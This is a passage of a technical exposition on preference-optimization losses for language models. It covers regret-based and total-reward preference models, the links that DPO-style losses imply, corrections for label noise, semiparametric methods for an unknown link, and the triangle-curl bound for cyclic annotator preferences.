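Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that under the KL penalty this equals β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Adding up the rewards from s_0 to s_T makes the values of all the states in between cancel:

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = Σ_t β log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_0) − V(s_T)

Suppose annotators compare two sequences by total reward, with a logistic link. V(s_0) cancels if both sequences start in the same state, and V(s_T) is zero if both end in a terminal state. Two complete responses to one prompt meet both conditions. V(s_0) is then β log Z(x), and the token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

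The conditions fail when a developer asks annotators to compare the first 20 steps of two coding agents' runs. If one agent has found the bug and the other has deleted the file, V(s_T) differs between the runs, but the policy's probabilities over those 20 steps do not include that difference. The conditions also fail for two excerpts from different conversations, because V(s_0) differs.

Randomness in a user's replies or a tool's outputs is also a problem, because it can change the total reward in ways that the policy's log-ratios do not reflect, even when both runs start from the same state and finish.

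The shift criterion has a multi-step version. Replacing r(s,a) with r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state that is zero in terminal states, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It changes the total reward of a sequence by Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so a preference model based on total reward fails the criterion for unfinished sequences, where Φ(s_T) need not be zero. The advantages do not change, because Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s).

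This suggests basing preferences on advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had already proposed such a model on other grounds. They define the regret of a sequence as the negative of its summed advantages, which measures how far the actions fall short of optimal ones. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In two clips, it starts five steps from the goal and takes two steps, towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. Without a KL penalty, the final states have values of −3 and −7, the regrets are 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of annotators will prefer the first clip.

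Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world driving task, and the regret model predicted them better than a model based on total reward did. The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions and judge them by more than their outcome. It does not fit an annotator who approves of buying a lottery ticket because it won, or one who cannot tell whether an agent's unfinished proof is making progress.

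Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method. Their main version rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising departure from a reference, so the advantage is simply β log π*(a|s). Substituting this into the regret model gives the loss

−log σ( Σ_w γ^t β log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − Σ_l γ^t β log π_θ(a_t|s_t) )

where the sums run over the preferred and rejected sequences, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. No value function needs to cancel, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, and this fixes the level of the advantages there. The sequences can therefore start and end anywhere, and the environment can be random. Hejna and colleagues also give a version with log(π_θ/π_ref), which reduces to DPO for complete responses to the same prompt when γ = 1.

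"Contrastive Preference Learning" proves that its method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, the method shares DPO's weakness that probability can move to actions nobody compared. To counter this, the paper multiplies the rejected sequence's summed log-probabilities by a number below one, so that raising the log-probabilities of both sequences equally lowers the loss.

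In five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, with one comparison for every two clips, Contrastive Preference Learning had a higher success rate than a method that learns a reward first. It also trained 1.6 times faster when learning from images. But the preferences came from a formula based on regret, so these tests could not show whether people judge by regret.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset to train simulated walking and hopping robots. The method scored 109 against 89 for the reward-learning baseline on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking preferences may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the method's success depends on how annotators decide. Later work, such as *Offline Safe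 Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on the method.

In the table below, d̂ is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses, and the losses for comparisons assume a logistic link.

| Model | What the annotator does | Does the shift cancel? | Resulting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett–Luce | Ranks several responses | Yes | −Σ_k log[ exp(r̂_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂_j) ] |
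| Rao–Kupper | Picks a response or declares a tie | Yes | Win: −log σ(d̂ − α); tie: −log[ (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d̂ − α) σ(−d̂ − α) ] |
| Davidson | Picks a response or declares a tie | Yes | Win: log(1 + e^(−d̂) + 2ν e^(−d̂/2)); tie: the same minus log(2ν e^(−d̂/2)) |
| Single rating, fixed standard | Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No | None containing only policies |
| KTO | Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Only if the reference point shifts too | Up: λ_D[1 − σ(r̂ − z)]; down: λ_U[1 − σ(z − r̂)] |
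| Total reward | Compares two sequences | Yes, with a common start, terminal ends and no randomness | DPO loss with log-ratios summed over steps |
| Regret | Compares two sequences | Yes, wherever they start or end | −log σ of the difference in summed, discounted β log π_θ |

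## When the link is wrong or unknown

The partition function cancels in every difference model, but the DPO loss also assumes a logistic link. If annotators' choices depend on reward differences through some other link, training still runs, but the inferred reward gaps are wrong. The size of the error depends on the loss, because each loss of this type implies its own link.

### The link that a loss implies

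Suppose the loss for each comparison is ψ(−Δ), where Δ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and ψ is an increasing function. In DPO, ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z). Now take one pair of responses, y and y', and let η be the true probability that an annotator prefers y. If the implicit reward of y is Δ higher than that of y', the average loss on this pair is

η ψ(−Δ) + (1 − η) ψ(Δ)

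Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

η / (1 − η) = ψ′(Δ) / ψ′(−Δ)

The right-hand side depends only on the loss and gives the odds at which training converges to a gap of Δ, so it defines the loss's implied link. For DPO the ratio is e^Δ, so the implied link is logistic. A loss of the form −log F(Δ), with F(z) + F(−z) = 1, implies the link F.

| Loss | Implied link | Fitted gap if 73% prefer y | Fitted gap if 88% prefer y |
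| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | σ(Δ) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential, e^(−Δ) | σ(2Δ) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Probit, −log Φ(Δ) | Φ(Δ) | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Squared, (Δ − ½)² | ½ + Δ | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − Δ) | A step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid, σ(−Δ) | None | Infinite | Infinite |

The exponential loss halves every gap, and halving β undoes this. IPO and SLiC, two variants of DPO, use the squared and hinge losses respectively. These losses change the ratios between gaps, which no choice of β can undo.

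If annotators follow a link that isn't logistic at any scale, and the data contain enough different reward gaps, no policy can match all the preference probabilities, however large the network. This is because DPO's implicit reward gaps always add up across three responses (the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C), while the log-odds of the preferences add up this way only under a logistic link. DPO therefore finds a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compared, as it does when the network is too limited.

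### Random flips flatten the link

Label noise is the simplest example. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a fraction ε of the recorded choices are flipped at random, perhaps through misclicks. For a true reward gap d, the probability that the data record a preference for the better response is

(1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(d)

The preference probability still depends only on the reward gap d, so the partition function cancels. But the link is now flatter and stays between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. With 10% flipped, even the worst response wins at least a tenth of its recorded comparisons, and DPO can never infer a reward gap above log 9, or about 2.2.

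Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips by changing the loss. Write L for the DPO loss on the recorded choice and L′ for the loss with the two responses swapped. Their corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) L − ε L′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of the corrected loss over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The implied-link formula leads to the same result, since it gives the corrected loss a link of exactly ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ).

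An older remedy, conservative DPO, uses (1 − ε) L + ε L′ instead. Its minimum satisfies σ(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) η, so it flattens the preference probabilities a second time. With 10% flips, the three losses infer these gaps for a single pair:

| True gap | Recorded choices for the better response | DPO | Conservative DPO | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
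| 2 | 80% | 1.42 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 4 | 89% | 2.05 | 1.44 | 4 |

Conservative DPO does solve a different problem, which is that DPO pushes the gap towards infinity on a pair with only one judgement. With 10% flips, the conservative loss stops the gap at 2.2. The corrected loss makes the problem worse. Its gradient weight is the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never falls below 0.125 with 10% flips, or below 2 with 40% flips. As a result, the loss on a single judgement has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

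A third option is to maximise the likelihood under the flattened link, with the loss −log(ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ)). Its implied link is correct, so with enough data its minimum is in the right place, even though its average differs from that of the clean DPO loss, the bias to which Chowdhury and colleagues object. The loss also never exceeds −log ε, which limits the damage from any one bad label. However, it is not convex.

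Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs on clean data. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that the data cover those features well, and that the developer knows ε. In practice, developers tune ε by cross-validation.

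They tested the loss on positive film reviews with GPT-2-large, using 10,000 training comparisons and flipping 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as for DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. We would expect this order from the shrinking gaps, but policies trained for the same number of steps can end up at different distances from the reference, so part of the corrected loss's advantage may come from moving further. Shrinkage also can't explain why the conservative loss beat the ordinary one, 0.87 to 0.78, when they trained a reward model and then ran PPO. The corrected loss reached 0.94 in that test.

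On dialogue with Llama 2 7B and ε set to 0.1, the win rate improved on the starting model by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

### Using only the majority's choice

Some methods avoid the need for a flip rate by giving up on the size of the gaps. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss. The average loss on a pair is then

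(2η − 1) ℓ(Δ) + (1 − η) K

Flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies 2η − 1 by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't move the minimum. The paper proves that the minimum for reward modelling also doesn't move when the two labels flip at different rates.

If the policy can fit each pair separately, the gap that minimizes the loss depends only on whether η is above or below one half, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority both push the gap to infinity. A network with limited capacity has to trade pairs off against each other, so a larger majority still has more influence on the fit.

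*Sign-SZPO* (2025) takes a similar approach in reinforcement learning. An earlier algorithm, ZPG, collects preferences from several annotators on each pair of trajectories, estimates the preference probability and inverts the link to get the reward difference. Sign-SZPO estimates only the sign of that difference and combines the signs by majority vote, so the link can be unknown.

The signs of the reward differences alone generally don't determine the best policy. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 produce the same majorities as rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, but the best policy for the second set produces the middle response nearly as often as the top one. Kallus notes that a policy trained on signs is still optimal for some reward that agrees with the majority on every pair. Recovering the sizes of the differences requires a stronger assumption.

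### What comparisons reveal when the link is unknown

Kallus assumes that one unknown, increasing link applies to every comparison. He also assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the optimal policy. For the KL penalty, the preference probability is then

p(y≻y'|x) = Ψ(t), where t = log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π*(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x) )

Econometricians call this a single-index model. The prompt and the responses affect the choice only through one number, the index t, and an unknown function Ψ turns that number into a probability. The optimal policy determines the index, so fitting the index means fitting the policy.

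When the link is unknown and annotators compare only three responses, their comparisons reveal the order of the reward gaps but not their relative sizes. Suppose the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, so the gaps are 3, 2 and 1. Rewards of 6, 1 and 0 give gaps of 6, 5 and 1, which have the same order, so some increasing link fits the data equally well with those rewards.

Richer data rule this out. Suppose two policies fit all the preference probabilities, each with its own link. Then one index must be an increasing function m of the other. For three responses to the same prompt, the first policy's gaps u and v add up to u + v, and the second policy's gaps must add up too:

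m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are m(u) = au with a > 0. Cubing, for example, fails because 1³ + 1³ = 2, while (1 + 1)³ = 8. The data therefore determine the index up to a positive scale factor.

The argument needs at least three possible responses per prompt. With only two, m only has to satisfy m(−u) = −m(u), which m(u) = u³ does. The gaps must also vary enough across prompts and responses to fill a continuous range. Annotators don't have to judge all three pairs for any one prompt, but each pair must have a chance of appearing in the data. The link must be the same for every prompt, although the cancellation does not require this.

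A fixed KL budget then determines the scale. All the indices that fit the data give the same family of policies as β varies, ordered by their distance from the reference, and fixing the budget determines which policy in the family is used. Kallus sets β after training by searching for the value at which the average divergence on a sample of prompts equals the budget. With m prompts, the resulting error in the policy is of order 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor.

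Sampling exactly from the rescaled policy takes a lot of compute for a language model. Kallus approximates it by mixing the outputs of the trained policy and the reference at each token, which works best when the two are close.

The budget alone corrects much of the error caused by a wrong link. In this example, three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, β = 1, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The last row of the table uses the link ½σ(4(d − s)) + ½σ(4(d + s)) with s = 1.5, which would describe a group of annotators in which half lean towards the response shown first and half towards the one shown second.

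| Annotators' link | Gaps that DPO fits | Policy with β = 1 | Policy at the correct KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 2.00 and 1.00 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| Logistic with 10% flips | 1.30 and 0.69 | 0.710, 0.193, 0.097 | 0.843, 0.116, 0.041 |
| Shifted mixture | 3.31 and 0.34 | 0.941, 0.034, 0.025 | 0.851, 0.084, 0.066 |

With 10% of labels flipped, almost all of DPO's error is in the scale, so choosing β to meet the budget nearly eliminates that error. Under the shifted mixture, the middle response ends up 1.3 times as likely as the worst one, when it should be 2.7 times as likely. But the average reward falls by only 0.01, because the best response has most of the probability either way.

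### Three ways to learn the policy

Kallus proposes three training methods that don't require the developer to specify a link.

Profiled SPO (Semiparametric Preference Optimization) scores each candidate policy by the likelihood of the data under the increasing link that fits best for that policy. Isotonic regression finds this link by sorting the comparisons by their index and averaging neighbouring groups wherever the win rate falls. If four equal groups have win rates of 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the fitted rates are 0.4, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9. In practice, training alternates between updating the policy and refitting the link. The fitted link has flat stretches that give the policy no gradient, so the method has to smooth the link.

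*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies the same alternation to sports results. The training error never rises between rounds, but once the link has changed, fitting the scores is no longer a convex problem, so the procedure can stop at a poor solution. The flat stretches in the link also produce exact ties between players whose scores differ, so Yamasaki ranks players by their total predicted win probability against all the others. Yamasaki reports that the method can improve predictions and rankings on football, baseball and tennis data. For a language model, a developer would have to estimate the link from comparisons across many prompts.

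Orthogonalised SPO replaces isotonic regression with a smooth local average of the outcomes at each value of the index. With its objective, small errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy. The local average doesn't have to increase with the index, so the method can't distinguish an index from its negative, which would favour the worst responses. Checking whether the index correlates positively with annotators' choices fixes the sign.

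Ranking SPO doesn't estimate a link. Each comparison lists a first and a second response, and the method looks for a policy whose index is higher when the first response won than when it lost. Any increasing link preserves this order. Because the method ranks comparisons against each other, it uses more than the sign of each gap.

Kallus proves that, under realisability and further regularity conditions, all three methods approach the optimal policy as data accumulate. He gives no rate for the profiled method. For simple classes of policies, the errors of the orthogonalised and ranking methods shrink at roughly 1/√n with n comparisons, provided the link is smooth enough for the orthogonalised method to estimate it well. For one richer class, the guaranteed rates are about n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised method and n^(−1/12) for ranking. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as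 much data with the orthogonalised method and about 4,000 times as much with ranking. If the network can't represent the optimal policy, each method approaches its own best approximation, and these can differ.

The ranking guarantee applies to an objective made of steps, which gradient methods can't optimise. The practical version, PoP-DPO, uses a logistic loss on pairs of comparisons:

log(1 + e^(−(Δ_i + Δ_j)))

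where Δ_i and Δ_j are the implicit gaps in two comparisons. The argument behind the implied-link formula applies here too. The loss fits e^(Δ_i + Δ_j) to the odds that both comparisons go one way rather than both the other, and this works for all pairs of comparisons only if each gap equals the log-odds. PoP-DPO therefore assumes a logistic link after all. Kallus suggests that general results on such losses could extend the guarantee to it, but they require the loss to approach its lowest value over all possible functions. Under another link, the function that achieves this is the log-odds, which doesn't add up across three responses, so no policy can produce it.

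### The experiments

Kallus first tested the methods on simulated data with 20-dimensional prompts, ten possible responses and a small neural network as the policy. Each of the 1,000 runs had 1,000 comparisons and a KL budget of 0.2. The link was the shifted mixture from the table above, with s between 0, where the link is logistic, and 1.5.

All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO's reward fell. PoP-DPO's reward held up for small shifts but fell for larger ones, as expected from its hidden logistic link. The profiled method was weaker but nearly unaffected by the shift, and the orthogonalised method was best throughout.

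The second experiment used the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with a KL budget of 0.5 and four repetitions. A reward model scored two responses to each prompt, and a simulated annotator chose between them using a shifted link. The methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO did worse as the shift grew. This time PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three alternatives, while the other two were noisy.

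The language-model test is weak evidence about the shape of the link. Each run made 25 updates on about 400 comparisons, and the evaluation used 64 prompts. The link was also gentler than the one in the simulation, because it lacked the factor of 4. At s = 1.5 it gives log-odds of 0.62 for a gap of 1 and 1.37 for a gap of 2, which is close to a rescaled logistic link. The simulation's link gives 0.24 and 2.76. For shifts up to 1.5, DPO's decline may be due more to weaker signals in the labels than to a wrong link shape. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

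### Whether the loss can ignore the choice model

The sigmoid shows why Zhou and colleagues' theorem about the two halves of a proper loss doesn't support their conclusion that a developer can pick any strictly increasing ψ and ignore how annotators choose.

Let p = σ(z) be the predicted probability that the first of two responses wins, and suppose annotators follow a logistic link. If the loss is p when the first response loses, the construction by Zhou and colleagues gives p − log p for when it wins. The average loss is

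η(p − log p) + (1 − η)p = p − η log p

which is lowest at p = η, the correct answer. DPO-style training uses the same function for both outcomes, so the loss for a win is σ(−z), or 1 − p. The average is then η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p, and any majority, however narrow, pushes p to 0 or 1.

A suitable loss therefore exists for every link, but a developer has to know the link to write the second half of the loss. The two halves match when ψ′ is itself the link, which Zhou and colleagues call the canonical, symmetric case. DPO is an example, since the derivative of log(1 + e^z) is σ(z). Training with a single function is correct in this case because the loss matches the choice model.

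Kallus shows that a developer doesn't need to know the link in advance, but must then either learn it from the data or use an objective that depends only on order. Both methods still assume that annotators' choices follow some increasing function of a reward difference, which is impossible if their preferences are cyclic.

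## Preferences that no single score can represent

A difference model can match almost any preference probability between two responses, because some reward gap produces it. With three responses A, B and C, the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps add up to the A-to-C gap, so the first two preference probabilities determine the third. If annotators' choices break that rule, no reward function can reproduce them, even with more data or a larger network.

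### The triangle test

Let L(y,y') be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y' for some prompt. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so L(y',y) = −L(y,y'). Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when the log-odds around every three responses sum to zero:

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = 0

For a single score to represent preferences among responses A, B and C under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. Each log-odds is a difference in rewards, so the sum is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), where each reward is added once and subtracted once.

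To show that the condition is also sufficient, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, construct the reward. Choose any response y₀ and let the reward of each response be its log-odds against y₀, so r(y) = L(y,y₀). The condition for y, y' and y₀ says

L(y,y') + L(y',y₀) + L(y₀,y) = 0

Moving the last two terms to the other side gives L(y,y') = L(y,y₀) − L(y',y₀) = r(y) − r(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

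The proof uses only the triangles that contain y₀, so a developer would not have to check the others. The condition is still demanding. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but their Bradley-Terry rewards have only 9 independent gaps, so the preference probabilities must satisfy 36 separate equations.

Luce gave an equivalent rule in 1959, in terms of probabilities:

p(A≻B) p(B≻C) p(C≻A) = p(A≻C) p(C≻B) p(B≻A)

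He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, interpret this to mean that cyclic answers are equally likely in either direction. Bradley-Terry therefore allows individual annotators to give cyclic answers, and rules out only a tendency to cycle in one direction more than the other. If three responses are equally good and an annotator judges each pair independently, each of the two possible cycles has a probability of 1/8, so a quarter of annotators would produce a cycle by chance.

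Most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses for each prompt, so they have no triangles to check. The restriction still applies to DPO, because the trained policy implies a preference probability for every pair of responses, and those probabilities always satisfy the restriction, whether or not the annotators' would.

### A wrong link and a cycle

Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 95%. Bradley-Terry requires the log-odds to sum to zero around the triangle, but here the sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 2.944 = −2.134. The model predicts from the first two percentages that annotators choose A over C only 69% of the time.

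These annotators have a consistent order, with A first and C last, and a difference model with another link can fit their preferences. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 work with any suitable link that gives 60% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 2. The shifted mixture from Kallus's simulations, in which half the annotators lean towards each position on the screen, comes close, giving 56%, 56% and 94% with those rewards.

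Suppose annotators choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. No increasing link with F(0) = ½ fits this cycle. Such a link gives a probability above one half only when the reward gap is positive, so the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

The argument rules out any model in which the higher-scoring response is preferred more often than not, even if the model doesn't use reward differences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that many alternatives to Bradley-Terry keep this assumption, including Plackett–Luce, energy-based models, and reward models that add up separate scores for several qualities.

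### Stochastic transitivity

Choice theorists use conditions called stochastic transitivity to describe how orderly a set of preference probabilities is. Suppose annotators choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of the other two choices, and strictly more often if both of those probabilities are above one half.

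Every difference model with an increasing link satisfies the strong condition. The gap from A to C is the sum of two nonnegative gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher probability. The example with 60%, 60% and 95% also satisfies the strong condition, but the cycle violates even the weak condition.

For three responses, strong transitivity is also enough to guarantee that some link fits. For four or more it is not, as Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show with an example about cars. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they have the same order for comfort. Buyers always take the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. The probabilities include:

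| Pair | Deciding factor | Probability of choosing the first car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Comfort | 6/8 |
| 3 and 4 | Comfort | 5/8 |
| 1 and 3 | Comfort | 7/8 |
| 2 and 4 | Fuel economy | 1 |

In a difference model, the first two rows imply that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4, so buyers should choose car 1 over car 3 more reliably than car 2 over car 4, but they do the opposite. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items from four up, some strongly transitive preferences stay a fixed distance from every difference model, so no choice of link can eliminate the error. Annotators who weigh accuracy against tone could easily produce the same pattern by ignoring tone whenever one answer is much more accurate.

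Random-utility models, in which annotators pick the response whose utility plus error is higher, need not satisfy the strong condition either. They satisfy it when the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, but correlated errors can break it. Suppose A′ is response A with a typo corrected, and B takes a different approach to the question. A and B both have a utility of 0, and A′ has a utility of 0.1. The errors are normally distributed, and annotators misjudge A and A′ in nearly the same way, so the difference between those two errors has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The difference between B's error and either of the others has a standard deviation of 1. Annotators then prefer A′ to A 84% of the time and choose equally often between A and B. Strong transitivity would require them to prefer A′ to B at least 84% of the time, but they do so only 54% of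 the time.

DPO handles this case badly. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward of B is 0.43 higher than that of A, because they so often prefer the corrected version of A to A itself. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B against A by about 70, although annotators have no preference between the two.

He and Natenzon reproduce a 1969 experiment with the same structure, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked people to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and people picked each one half the time when comparing them. People picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other.

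These results satisfy an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. It requires the probability of choosing A over C to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. He and Natenzon prove that this condition holds exactly when the preference probability has the form

F( (u(y) − u(y')) / d(y,y') )

where d is a distance between the two responses. The distance measures how hard they are to compare, which is what Bradley-Terry lacks. The table lists the main conditions from strictest to loosest, for a finite set of responses and choices that are never certain.

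| Condition on the preference probabilities | Equivalent model |
| --- | --- |
| Log-odds around every triangle sum to zero | Bradley-Terry, σ(u − u') |
| A consistency rule covering any number of pairs at once, which the cars violate | Difference model, F(u − u') |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | G(u, u'), increasing in u and decreasing in u' |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | F((u − u')/d), where d is a distance |
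| Weak stochastic transitivity | F((u − u')/d), where d is any positive number for each pair |

If u is the reward, the partition function also cancels in the last two models, because the rewards still enter only as a difference. The link in effect varies from pair to pair. A developer who knew d for each pair could divide the implicit reward gap by it and train as usual. But under weak transitivity d is unrestricted, so annotators' choices determine only the order of the scores. Any other scores in the same order would fit equally well with different values of d.

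Random-utility models can violate weak transitivity too. In the standard example, the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B are equally common, so A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) traces this example to Condorcet's paradox of 1785, in which three groups each have consistent preferences and the cycle appears only when those preferences are pooled.

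### What DPO learns from the cycle

Each preference in the two-thirds cycle has log-odds of log 2, or 0.69, so the sum around the triangle is 3 log 2, or 2.08.

Suppose annotators compare the three pairs equally often and the network can give each response any score. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. In the cycle, every response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores predict the same share. Because the loss is convex in the scores, only equal scores minimize it.

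The reference policy is the only policy with equal implicit rewards for all three responses, so DPO returns it, whatever the value of β.

Training would give the same result if annotators could not tell the three responses apart. In the cycle, though, annotators have a clear majority preference on every pair, and the trained policy reflects none of these preferences. Returning the reference policy is not obviously wrong, because the votes are symmetric across the three responses and give no reason to favour any one of them. Methods that accept cycles need another definition of the best policy before they can improve on this result.

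Equal scores predict one half for every pair, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, per comparison. A predictor that could assign two-thirds to each majority choice separately would have a loss of 0.637, which is 0.057 lower. Wills and colleagues assume that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the three responses are equally likely, a third of the comparisons pair a response with itself and add no excess loss, so the average excess is two-thirds of 0.057, or 0.038.

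### Triangle-curl and the loss that remains

Wills and colleagues generalise this calculation. They draw three responses to a prompt independently, add up the true log-odds around the triangle, square the sum and average it over prompts and draws:

I = E[ ( L(y₁,y₂) + L(y₂,y₃) + L(y₃,y₁) )² ]

This average, called the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from cases with zero probability. For the cycle, the squared sum is 4.32 when the three draws are all different, which happens with probability 2/9, and zero otherwise, so the triangle-curl is I = 0.96.

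The triangle-curl measures how far the log-odds are from being score differences. To find the closest score differences, give each response a score equal to its average log-odds against a random response. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves a remainder that no score can represent. With three equally likely responses, the split is:

| Example | Pair | Log-odds | From scores | Remainder |
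| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 60%, 95% | A over B | 0.41 | 1.12 | −0.71 |
| | B over C | 0.41 | 1.12 | −0.71 |
| | C over A | −2.94 | −2.23 | −0.71 |
| Two-thirds cycle | Each pair | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The mean square of the remainder is always I/3. Wills and colleagues convert this into a bound on the loss using the curvature of the logistic loss, which is at most 1/4. An error of e in the log-odds therefore adds at most e²/8 to the loss. If the network can represent the closest score differences, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most 1/8 of I/3, or I/24. Otherwise, the bound has a second term for the network's own error.

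For the cycle, I/24 is 0.040, just above the true excess of 0.038. The bound is much looser in other cases:

| Preferences | Triangle-curl | Upper bound on excess loss | Lowest excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds cycle | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 60%, 60%, 95% | 1.01 | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| Log-odds of 10 for A over B, B over C and A over C | 22.2 | 0.93 | Below 0.0001 |

A large triangle-curl does not always mean a large loss. In the last row, annotators almost never disagree. Scores that put A about 19 ahead of C instead of 10 are far off in log-odds, but with either gap nearly everyone would choose A, so the error adds very little to the loss.

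The lower bound therefore also requires the true and predicted probabilities to lie between δ and 1 − δ. The loss then has a minimum curvature, and the excess is at least δ²I/6. For the cycle, δ can be as high as one-third, which gives a lower bound of 0.018. The proof first obtains the stronger bound δ(1 − δ)I/6 and then simplifies it. Without that simplification, the lower bound for the cycle is 0.036, close to the true value.

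The first two rows also have almost the same triangle-curl, although another link would fit the 60%, 60% and 95% preferences and no link fits the cycle. The triangle-curl measures departure from Bradley-Terry, so it does not distinguish a wrong link from a cycle. Replacing the log-odds with F⁻¹(p), the score gap implied by probability p under another link F, tests that link instead. The sum is then zero for the 60%, 60% and 95% preferences if F fits them, but for the cycle it is 3F⁻¹(2/3), which is positive for every link.

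### Why a larger network does not help

A larger network does not help with cyclic preferences, because it still computes one score per response, and the differences between those scores sum to zero around any triangle of responses. AuxDPO does not help either, because the differences between the numbers it adds to the implicit rewards also sum to zero.

Wills and colleagues make the point precisely for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The best network whose depth is of order D and whose width is of order N has an excess loss of at most

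C (DN)^(−4h/d) + I/24

where C is a constant, d is the number of input dimensions and h, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the ideal score is. Growing the network shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second as it was. If the network's scores are also bounded and the true preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the lower bound applies to every network size, so the excess loss cannot fall to zero.

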